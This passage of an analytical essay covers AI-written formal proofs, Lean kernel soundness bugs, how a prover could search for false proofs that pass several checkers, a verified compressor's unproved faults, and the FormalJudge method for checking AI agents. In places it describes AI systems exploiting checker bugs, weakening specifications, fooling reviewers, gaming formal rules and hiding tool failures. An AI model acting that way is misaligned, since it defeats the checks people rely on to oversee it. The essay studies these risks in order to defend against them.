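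Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of this classification in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which is 43.1 million lines long. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to take another route around this problem.

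The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. To write this in Lean, someone must first define everything on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's final statement is short, but Buzzard found that the file containing it depends on more than 250,000 lines of other code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. They are part of a library called Tau Ceti. AI systems write and review the library, while people decide what it should cover and set the review criteria.

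Some Lean users had instead wanted people to write the statement. When Wu (2024) asked in *The state of finite simple groups* how far the community had got with these groups, Commelin answered that even if AI did the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand". A handwritten statement already existed in an older version of Lean. Van Doorn (2019) explained in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* that it gives a presentation for most of the sporadic groups. A presentation is a list of generators and the equations they satisfy, which a reader can compare with the published one.

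Nobody seems to have audited Axiom's statement that carefully yet. In November 2026 Buzzard wrote that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought Axiom's proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

The proof rules out any mistake that leaves a group off the list. Suppose an agent had mistyped an equation and so defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one. The real sporadic group is finite and simple but would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and the kernel would have rejected every attempt to prove it.

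It doesn't rule out a mistake that lets too much onto the list. In the 2024 discussion, Mario Carneiro recalled that people had once suggested defining a sporadic group as "the group which is simple and has order" such-and-such, where the order is the number of elements. If all 26 definitions were like this, the theorem would mean only that every finite simple group outside the families has one of 26 sizes. That statement is true but much weaker than the classification, and a proof of it would pass every check in Lean.

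Mathematicians can guard against this by proving things about the definitions. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves each group's size and simplicity. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's definitions describe the same groups as Höhn's, an error would survive only if it were in both. That would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest. Alternatively, an expert could read the 5,600 lines, which is a lot of work but much less than reading 43.1 million.

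### Do people have to trust the AI that wrote the proof?

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, look for ways to compare AI models on problems too hard for people to grade. They doubt that formal proofs written by AI are a general solution. They argue that if such a proof is short enough to inspect, people could have verified the result informally, and if nobody can inspect it, people have to rely on the same AI system they set out to test.

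Nobody has read Claude's 13 million lines, but the case for accepting the steps of the proof doesn't depend on Claude being honest or good at mathematics, because the kernel would reject a wrong step whoever wrote it. People do have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer, but they can examine these without understanding the AI system.

The argument about short proofs isn't convincing either, because a formal check can be worth having even when a person could read the whole proof. Shortly before Buzzard received the 1,076-line file, he read another AI-written exposition and missed a false claim in it. A company's formalization tool then found an explicit counterexample to it.

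A hostile AI system could attack the checking process instead. Because Lean code can run other programs, a file could contain code that tampers with the computer compiling it. Buzzard compiled Claude's proof in a sandbox for this reason. The comparator also runs in a sandbox, and according to Lean it exports each proof and rechecks it independently.

Marro and colleagues also argue that proof assistants need extensive human guidance and that many important tasks are hard to formalize. The first objection is out of date, at least for mathematics like Fermat's theorem. The second still holds wherever people can't state exactly what they want to know.

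Their remaining objection, that the specification itself may be wrong, is the strongest. A person wrote the statement of Fermat's theorem, and the comparator checked that Claude's proof established that statement. For the classification, AI systems wrote both the definitions and the proof, so anyone who relies on that theorem without reading the definitions is trusting those systems about what it means.

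Buzzard's evidence, that Axiom managed to prove the statement, is also much weaker if whoever wrote the definitions is hostile. People don't choose the effects of their honest mistakes, and a mistake that drops a group from the list makes the theorem impossible to prove. A hostile author would choose a change that weakens the statement, which would make it easier to prove. To rule out such a change, someone has to read the definitions or prove enough about them.

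## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two checkers accepted

The case for believing Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on Lean's kernel rejecting invalid steps. In July 2026, before Anthropic released that proof, the kernel and an independent checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive computer searches had found no exception.

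*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives the order of events. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the second kernel that Anthropic's team later ran on the Fermat proof. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone with such a proof can "prove" any theorem. Gopinathan reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

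Kumar's disproof didn't fool people for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, calls it cheeky publicity for Kumar's company, which uses a different checker, Candle, that he helped write. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the disproof could find out that it was a cheat, and so could Claude.

Several signs suggested that something was wrong with the disproof. It sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel instead of writing it as ordinary Lean code. When the same definition is written in the ordinary way, Lean reports an error before the kernel receives it. Lean's interactive display also gives an error when a user tries to inspect the definition. So reviewers caught what both checkers had missed, but a sudden answer to a famous problem attracts unusual attention from experts. A false proof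 of something everybody already expected to be true would attract less.

### Two unrelated bugs

When the kernel processed certain definitions that nest one type inside another, a bug made it drop an argument without first checking the argument's type. Lean's soundness depends on every part of a proof having the right type, and the bug could let through something with the wrong type. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the programming, not in Lean's logical rules.

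Nanoda did check that argument, but the version Kumar used had its own bug in how it handled a different kind of expression. The kernel would accept anything as the argument, so the disproof could use an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and nanoda had a fix for it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

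The comparator protects the meaning of a theorem's statement from tampering, but the bug worked even against people who used it, according to the release note (Lean, 2026). The comparator would have compared the statement correctly and then passed the proof to the faulty kernel.

Some Lean users suggested restricting the commands that let a file send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a malformed definition wherever it comes from.

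### Why a second checker helps less against a search

Suppose false proofs arise by accident, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of them. If the checkers fail independently, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that both accept a given false proof is one in 100 million. If a million such proofs were submitted, the chance that at least one would get past both checkers is about 1 per cent.

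A prover that searches for a false proof both checkers will accept needs far fewer attempts. Both checkers are public, so it can run them itself and use each result to guide the next attempt. It varies the proof until the first checker accepts it, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. It then keeps the part that worked and varies the rest until the second checker accepts as well, which takes another 10,000. The search takes about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million, or 1/p + 1/q instead of 1/(pq). Adding a third checker of the same quality makes accepting a false proof by chance 10,000 times rarer but adds only 10,000 attempts to the search.

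This calculation assumes that one proof can exploit both faults at once. Often it can't, because a trick that gets past one checker may be something the other rejects. Kumar's disproof could exploit both because the kernel put no condition on the argument it dropped.

The search also fails if one of the checkers has no fault that the prover can find. Against a determined prover, whether a checker has such a fault therefore matters more than how rarely a fault does harm by accident. Suppose each checker has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault the prover can find. If these chances are independent, the probability that every checker has one is 4 per cent with two checkers and about one in 3,000 with five. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all the checkers share a single such fault. The probability that all five fail is then about 5 per cent, and adding more checkers cannot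 bring it below 5 per cent.

Two checkers can share a fault. Lean4Lean, another kernel for Lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmers had carried over the official treatment of these definitions. Two programs written separately could also share a fault if their programmers misunderstood the same rule. To add much protection against an attacker, a second checker needs different code and preferably different authors.

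It also needs to be up to date. Anyone, including an AI system that can search the web, can learn from a published bug report where the old version fails. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's disproof. After the incident, the public comparator website began running nanoda by default and tracking its updates daily.

### More bugs in the same year

A few months earlier, in March 2026, Tristan Stérin had used Claude Opus 4.6 to run a similar search for kernel bugs in proof assistants. He found seven proofs of False in Rocq, as Coq is now called, and none in the official Lean kernel. This was some evidence for Lean, but only about bugs that a searcher with that model could find. By the summer, people had stronger models and began to find bugs.

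Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof. The bug was less serious because a hostile program could use it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The comparator keeps the program and the kernel in separate processes, so people who used it were safe.

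After Kumar's disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI went through the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The 10 August release notes (Lean, 2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Only two, Kumar's and one of the later ones, affected people who relied on the comparator.

Another bug turned up in August. Lean's developers run a website, the Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel to be run on a common set of tests. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* gives each kernel a proof of False that the official kernel accepted up to version 4.33.0. Of the 18 checkers listed, 12 reject it, including nanoda, Lean4Lean and the repaired official kernel. Four accept it, one of them an old official version, and the other two give no verdict. Some of the 12 have names like "sokonanoda"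 and "still-nanoda", which suggests that they borrow from nanoda, so the 12 rejections probably aren't all independent.

In September the security company Trail of Bits described a Lean bug outside the kernel in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug involved a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof use the result of a compiled program if the user chooses to trust the compiler. Trail of Bits combined the two answers to get a contradiction, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

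Lean adds an axiom whenever a proof trusts the compiler in this way. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the short proof would see a fourth one next to the three standard ones, and the build that Anthropic's team used for its own proof would have failed on this one. The kernel had correctly derived the result from a false assumption. An overseer who checked only that Lean accepted the proof, and didn't read the list of axioms, would have missed that assumption.

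On Xena, Buzzard calls the truth "more subtle" than either the conclusion that these discoveries leave "checked in Lean" meaning very little or the belief that Lean code settles everything. The July bugs in the kernel mattered only when somebody bypassed Lean's ordinary way of entering definitions, which an attacker might do but a mathematician who makes a slip in a proof doesn't. The kernel routinely catches mistakes like sign errors, one of which has led to the retraction of three of the papers that OpenAI released in October without Lean code.

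### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura's answer to the bugs is more kernels. A talk from Lean in June 2026 had already explained that when two independent kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. Lean makes this possible by storing each proof as a complete object that any other program can check.

There is an older alternative. *HOL Light*, a set of slides about the proof assistant of that name, describes two ways to keep the trusted code small. In the de Bruijn approach, the system generates a complete proof for a separate, simple checker. In the LCF approach, a small kernel carries out every inference as a sequence of primitive steps, and the rest of the program can create theorems only by calling the kernel. An LCF system doesn't need to store the proof.

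Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prefers the LCF approach. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car in case yours breaks down. In Kumar's case, the second checker also accepted the false disproof. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no independent checker that had detected a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the bugs Selsam found. This weakens Paulson's point but doesn't refute it, because although nanoda would have blocked attacks using those bugs, a deliberate search uncovered them.

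His argument about what belongs in a kernel is stronger. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, including the nested ones that caused the trouble in July. HOL Light and Isabelle, another proof assistant, derive such definitions by proof from a few basic principles. This is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light or its close relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice.

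The two approaches are compatible, since a smaller kernel is less likely to contain a fault and a second kernel makes faults in the first harder to exploit. Lean's developers have begun to pursue both. Arthur Adjedj is writing simpler kernels for Lean, and Breitner has a project that translates complicated definitions into simpler ones, which a checker for a simpler theory could then verify.

### Proving that the checker is correct

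A kernel is a program, so people can specify what it should do and try to prove that it does. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a kernel written in Lean itself for this reason. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. The work of verifying it had already exposed one soundness bug, but in July 2026 the proof of correctness didn't yet cover the part of the kernel where Kumar's bug was. De Moura says that trying to finish that part of the proof would have revealed the bug, because nobody could have proved the faulty code correct.

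By October Lean had another kernel, con-leche, with a finished proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. This means that all the accepted definitions and theorems can be read together as true statements about sets. False isn't true under any reading, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it if the theorem holds and the computer runs the program correctly. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

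Trusting con-leche still requires trusting other software. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through an invalid proof. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which reduces this risk. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same bug, so running both versions gives good protection against compiler bugs.

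The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Lean's rules are consistent exactly if standard set theory is still consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of enormous infinite set. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) also show that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is one of these statements, so if Lean could genuinely disprove it, the extended set theory could too.

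Lean now comes with the outside kernels nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-leche's Rust translation, and a single command checks a project with all of them and the official kernel. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels won't scale to the largest planned libraries. One existing project has more than 50 million lines, and some users have proposed libraries of over a billion.

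### The people who understand the kernel

All this work requires people to understand a small program and the rules it is meant to follow, instead of a proof of millions of lines. Few people know a kernel well enough to find a missing check, and everyone else depends on them. In July, their knowledge let them explain the failure, so Gopinathan could isolate the fault, the developers could add the missing check, and anyone could then run old proofs through the repaired kernel. An opaque neural network that wrongly approved the disproof would have been much harder to repair.

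Max and Thomas disagree about whether such people will keep up. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year of their post, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes the comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement. Both expect more soundness bugs.

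Max is betting that it will happen. AI companies train models on Lean problems, and this training rewards any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug. If the companies also penalize the cheating their reviewers notice, he fears the models will learn to fool the reviewers too.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code of the kind these exploits use, is betting against. He thinks exploits are brittle and Lean gives people many ways to examine a suspicious proof. For example, they can have a program write every definition back out as ordinary code and see which ones fail, which would have exposed Kumar's disproof. This is safe because the file the comparator exports contains the definitions and proofs but no executable code. He is more worried about size, because a small exploit is easy to find on its own, but an AI system can produce 100 million lines to put around it.

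## A verified compression program and the gap between a theorem and behaviour

Even a kernel without bugs establishes only the theorem it checks. In pure mathematics, that theorem is usually what people want to know. With software, people want to know what a program will do when it runs on a real computer and opens files from strangers, and a theorem may cover only part of that. In early 2026, AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct. In April, a tester found two faults in the program, though the proof was sound.

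### What the theorem covers

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on de Moura's website, describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization had Claude convert the library with little guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean program, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. It also began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the project took about 660 Claude sessions over two months.

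The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data x smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) returns exactly the original data, or decompress(compress(x, ℓ)) = x, at every compression level ℓ. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try.

The size limit of one gibibyte comes from Claude's proof rather than from compression itself. The proof allowed the computation a limited number of steps, which were enough for that size. By June, a talk from Lean described a version in which the user sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

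The theorem covers data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but not what the decompressor does with a file an attacker has crafted. It also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the equation, as would one that uses a private format no other program can read. Lean-zip has further theorems about its components, and the tests from zlib guard against a private format.

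A different theorem can cover hostile files. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. The decompressor builds a table from probabilities listed in the file and uses it to jump from one state to the next. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that, for any probabilities the program accepts, no jump leads outside the table. By contrast, the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

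ImperialViolet suggests that AI systems may also make proofs easier to repair when a program changes. Most of the work left for people would then be choosing what to prove.

### Two faults outside the proof

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April 2026 that a programmer spent testing lean-zip with a Claude agent. The programmer first removed all the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it knew the code was verified. Claude then used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. Its 16 fuzzers ran lean-zip more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

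One fault was in the code that opens ZIP archives. An archive lists the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the number against the archive's own size. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) could crash the program. Someone could send such files repeatedly to keep a website from working, which is a denial-of-service attack. The ordinary unzip program checks the sizes first. The crash didn't contradict any theorem, because nobody had proved one about lean-zip's archive code.

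The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. This arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then copied in the file's contents and overwrote whatever came next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use an error like this to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that point, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

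The runtime was part of lean-zip's trusted base. The theorem is about mathematical functions on lists of bytes, and it applies to the running program only if the compiler and runtime carry out those functions faithfully.

Apart from these faults, the results were very good. Claude found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean and, without knowing it was verified, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". The blog post compares this with a 2011 study that found bugs in the unverified part of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but none in its verified optimizations.

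### Did the proof fail?

A critic described the episode as someone finding real problems in formally verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in the archive code and the runtime, neither of which was verified. He conceded that the denial of service was arguably a problem in the verified code, but only because a specification was missing.

He is right that the theorem held as stated. Because it was precise, people could tell that neither fault contradicted it, and Lean's developers could repair the runtime without changing the proof.

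But the public claim had been broader than the theorem. In March, de Moura's talk *Lean* had presented lean-zip with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is true of the data someone compresses, up to the size limit, but not of the files attackers send to the decompressor. A company that unpacks its customers' archives needs the whole program to keep running, including the parts without theorems, which attackers will look for. The defence therefore supports the theorem but not the claim that the program had been proved correct, and anyone who relies on such a proof needs a list of what it doesn't cover.

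A specification can also be wrong about the code it does cover. In February, during a public dispute with the company Cryspen, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three bugs in Cryspen's verified cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method, and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

De Moura's essay recommends a good way to avoid such mistakes. Someone writes a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI system proves that its fast program gives the same results. This works for compression, where people can agree on the right output, but nobody has an obviously correct program for deciding whether an AI agent has respected a customer's privacy.

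### FormalJudge: from a request to a proof

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending email or booking travel. Developers often check an agent by having another language model read the record of its actions and give an opinion. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only for smaller questions and leaves the conclusion to a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold.

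In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris costing at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay starting on 15 March.

| Step | In the example | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the request into separate conditions | One condition on cost, one on dates | A model's reading of the request |
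| Copy facts from structured parts of the record | $450, $300, 15 March, 16 March | An ordinary program and an accurate record |
| Answer questions that need interpretation | None needed here; elsewhere, "Did the agent admit that a tool had failed?" | A model's reading of events |
| Write the conditions and facts in Dafny, a language for verified programs | Total ≤ 800; if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival | A model's translation |
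| Decide whether all the conditions hold | The cost is fine, but the hotel starts a day too early | The solver Z3, with a guarantee relative to the code and facts |

The solver correctly finds a violation. But the user asked for a hotel from the day of arrival, and the formal condition only requires check-in on that day or later. A hotel booked from 20 March would have passed. The solver can't catch this mistake, because it receives only the formula, not the user's request.

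The guarantee is therefore that the conclusion follows from the conditions and facts that a model supplied. It covers one record of past actions, not the agent's neural network or what the agent will do next.

Small errors can accumulate before the solver starts. One set of tests used 15 yes-or-no questions. If a model answers each correctly 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, all 15 answers are right only 86 per cent of the time, although not every mistake changes the verdict. Zhou and colleagues say that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from breaking down the request and extracting facts. The solver ignores the agent's explanations, so they claim that FormalJudge is immune to persuasion. But the model that supplies the facts reads some of the agent's words and could be misled by them.

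### How well FormalJudge worked

The researchers tested FormalJudge, with Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model, on records of seven AI agents' actions, and compared it with Claude judging the same records directly. Averaged over the seven agents, FormalJudge raised accuracy from 60 to 76 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests for harmful use of tools, and from 66 to 75 per cent on VitaBench, which has tasks like ordering food and booking travel. On Deceivers, which tests whether agents make up results when their tools fail, it raised accuracy from 65 to 94 per cent.

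In one Deceivers task, an agent had to summarize a document about media ethics. The tool for reading the document failed, but the agent wrote a confident policy memo and didn't mention the failure. Claude, judging directly, called this honest. FormalJudge established that a tool had failed, that the agent had given a substantial answer, and that it hadn't disclosed the problem. Its formula classifies that combination as deception.

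Small models could also judge larger ones this way. With FormalJudge, a model with 7 billion parameters detected deception by a model with 72 billion with over 90 per cent accuracy. The accuracy of ordinary judging methods fell from 78–85 per cent on the smallest agents to 62–71 per cent on the largest.

There are reasons to be careful with these measured error rates. The correct answers for the first two benchmarks came largely from a vote among three leading AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. On Deceivers, the researchers had decided in advance that an agent was deceptive if its tools were broken and it gave a substantial answer without disclosing the failure, which is almost the same as FormalJudge's formula. The high score is therefore good evidence that models can answer the small questions, but weaker evidence that the formula would catch other kinds of deception.

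It's also unclear how much the solver contributed. When Claude wrote Python programs to check the agents, it averaged only 75 per cent on Deceivers. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny is better because it can prove that a property holds for all inputs, while a Python check covers only particular cases. But each judgement here concerns a single case, and once the facts are settled, the formula is a few ands, ors and nots that Python can evaluate just as well. The improvement probably comes mostly from asking small, well-chosen questions. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that extracts facts and then judges without a solver, which would help settle this, but their main results don't include it.

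### "Do not share private data"

Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent not to share private data. A plausible formal version is:

*For every message m that the agent sends and every patient p, if the recipient of m is outside the clinic, then m does not contain p's name, email address or phone number.*

An ordinary program can check this by searching the messages for matching text. If the clinic has a complete record of messages and an accurate list of patients, the verdict is certain.

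Suppose the agent writes to a marketing company, "The retired judge at 12 Mill Lane takes lithium." The message contains no name, email address or phone number, so it satisfies the rule. Anyone who knows the street can still work out who the patient is. The clinic could add addresses and occupations to the rule, but the agent could still identify a patient as the man who won last year's chess tournament. The rule is also too strict, because it stops the agent from sending a patient's prescription to the pharmacy under the patient's name.

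A rule closer to what the clinic means would forbid any message that lets an outsider learn something the patient hasn't agreed to reveal. No program can check that by matching text, so a language model would have to judge what each message reveals, and the proof would then depend on the model's judgement. A more precise rule would rely less on a model but would still permit some harmful messages.

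Zhou and colleagues' paper contains two versions of a rule for sharing personal data outside an organization. One requires the agent to warn the user and ask for confirmation, while the other requires that the user has confirmed. Read literally, the first version permits an agent that has warned and asked the user to share the file even if the user answers "no". The second forbids that, but permits sharing without a warning if the user has confirmed. A solver could find such differences by searching for a case that one version permits and the other forbids, but a person would still have to decide which version is right.

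De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. That is true of the theorem, but an agent can still game the rule. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents were shown the formal rules they had broken and tried again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent, while a small Qwen model's rose only from 30.8 to 49.4. Such feedback is useful if the rule is good, but an agent that knows the exact rule also knows what it doesn't forbid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design agents that satisfy specifications while pursuing hidden objectives.

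Like a mathematical statement, a rule can be too weak without anything signalling the problem. The pharmacy will complain if the clinic's rule blocks prescriptions, but if the rule permits the message about the judge, the check passes and the mistake may go unnoticed. The clinic therefore needs people to look for harmful actions that the rule allows before an agent finds them.

Someone also has to choose between competing aims, such as protecting patients and getting them their prescriptions. The essay notes that specifications for systems such as medical devices and voting systems encode values as well as logic. Publishing the formal rule lets other people see the choice and object to it, but doesn't settle who should make it.

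### Who answers for the verdict?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give accountability as another reason for people to understand what they approve. They argue that even if AI systems could verify their own work perfectly, this would establish only that the work was correct. They think that in high-stakes fields, a person who understands the content must also be accountable for it and accept responsibility for its use. They propose storing what AI systems have learned as readable claims, each with its evidence, its limits and a record of who has validated it.

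Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that people can be responsible for a system without anyone understanding all of it. Full understanding is rarely possible for large software. People do need to know exactly what is being claimed and on what assumptions, and be able to inspect the evidence independently of the AI system that produced it. Someone must be responsible for accepting the claim and whatever remains unknown, and must be able to act if something goes wrong. People must also notice when a change to the system invalidates the old evidence.

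On this view, a formal proof is good evidence partly because its limits are explicit. For lean-zip, a responsible engineer could have recorded, without reading any of the proof, that the theorem covers data under one gibibyte, assumes a correct runtime and doesn't cover the archive code. That record would have included both places where Claude later found faults, the runtime and the archive code.

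Liu and colleagues ask for too much if "the content" includes every step of the evidence. But they are right that someone has to understand the specification, here the clinic's privacy rule, because the solver can't check whether it is the rule the clinic wanted.

Naming a responsible person doesn't help if that person can only press "approve". Dykstra calls someone in this position a "liability sink", who takes the blame but can't understand or challenge what the system does. To avoid this, the clinic's reviewer needs to see the rule and the parts of the record behind each fact, and needs the time and authority to stop a message. FormalJudge partly meets these needs, since in some of its examples the model gives brief evidence for each fact it extracts.

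If the message about the judge gets out, telling him that the solver found no violation won't explain why. The person who approved the rule can explain what it was meant to prevent and why it let the message through, and can change the rule.

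## Proofs about what a small neural network does

FormalJudge checks a record of an agent's past actions, not the neural network that chose them. But a trained network is a fixed list of numbers with fixed rules for combining them with an input, so a claim about its outputs is mathematical, and someone could in principle prove it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such a claim in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for a network small enough that they could also work out how it operates.

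### Certifying the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer and only about 8,300 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, a copy answered correctly for 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

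All the copies work in much the same way. The layer gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weight grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. If the input is 12, 50, 31 and 7, the 50 gets more than ten billion times as much weight as the 31, so the network in effect copies the 50. If the input has a 49 instead of the 31, the 50 gets only about 3.4 times as much weight as the 49, which leaves less room for error.

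Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. People wrote this argument, and others can read it. The second part is the calculation for one particular network, which takes millions or trillions of steps that nobody reads.

The simplest calculation is to run the network on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, inputs and count the right answers. The result is exact, but getting it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each further number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64. The researchers could feasibly do this only for inputs of up to four numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments, which is far too many to check this way.

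A shorter proof has to exploit how the network works. The layer takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so the proof only needs to test simplified inputs. For 12, 50, 31 and 7, it keeps the largest number, 50, and the last one, 7, and fills the other two places without ever using 12 and 31 together. If the network gets all these simplified inputs right, it must also get the original right. Otherwise, the proof counts the original as wrong, even though the network may answer it correctly, so the certified accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

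| What the proof does | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Tests only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers together, assuming the worst about them | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same with a cruder way of adding two quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the last two rows. Some of the crudest certified an accuracy of about 0.0003 per cent, which is true but too low to be useful. Among strategies with proofs of similar length, the certified accuracy was higher for networks that fitted the researchers' simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler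 one gives a shorter proof.

The certified figure holds whatever the network's parameters are, even if someone chose them to deceive the checker. But it is an average over inputs. A certificate of 95.3 per cent allows the network to fail on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and doesn't identify them. If an attacker can choose the input, an overseer needs a different theorem, for example that the network never gives a certain output.

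### Why small errors ruin short proofs

Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations and allowing for the error. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of between −1 and 1 to some total. If nobody can show how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If each error is either −1 or 1, with equal chance and independently of the others, the total error will usually be around 10 in size.

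Even in the one-layer network, when the researchers approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

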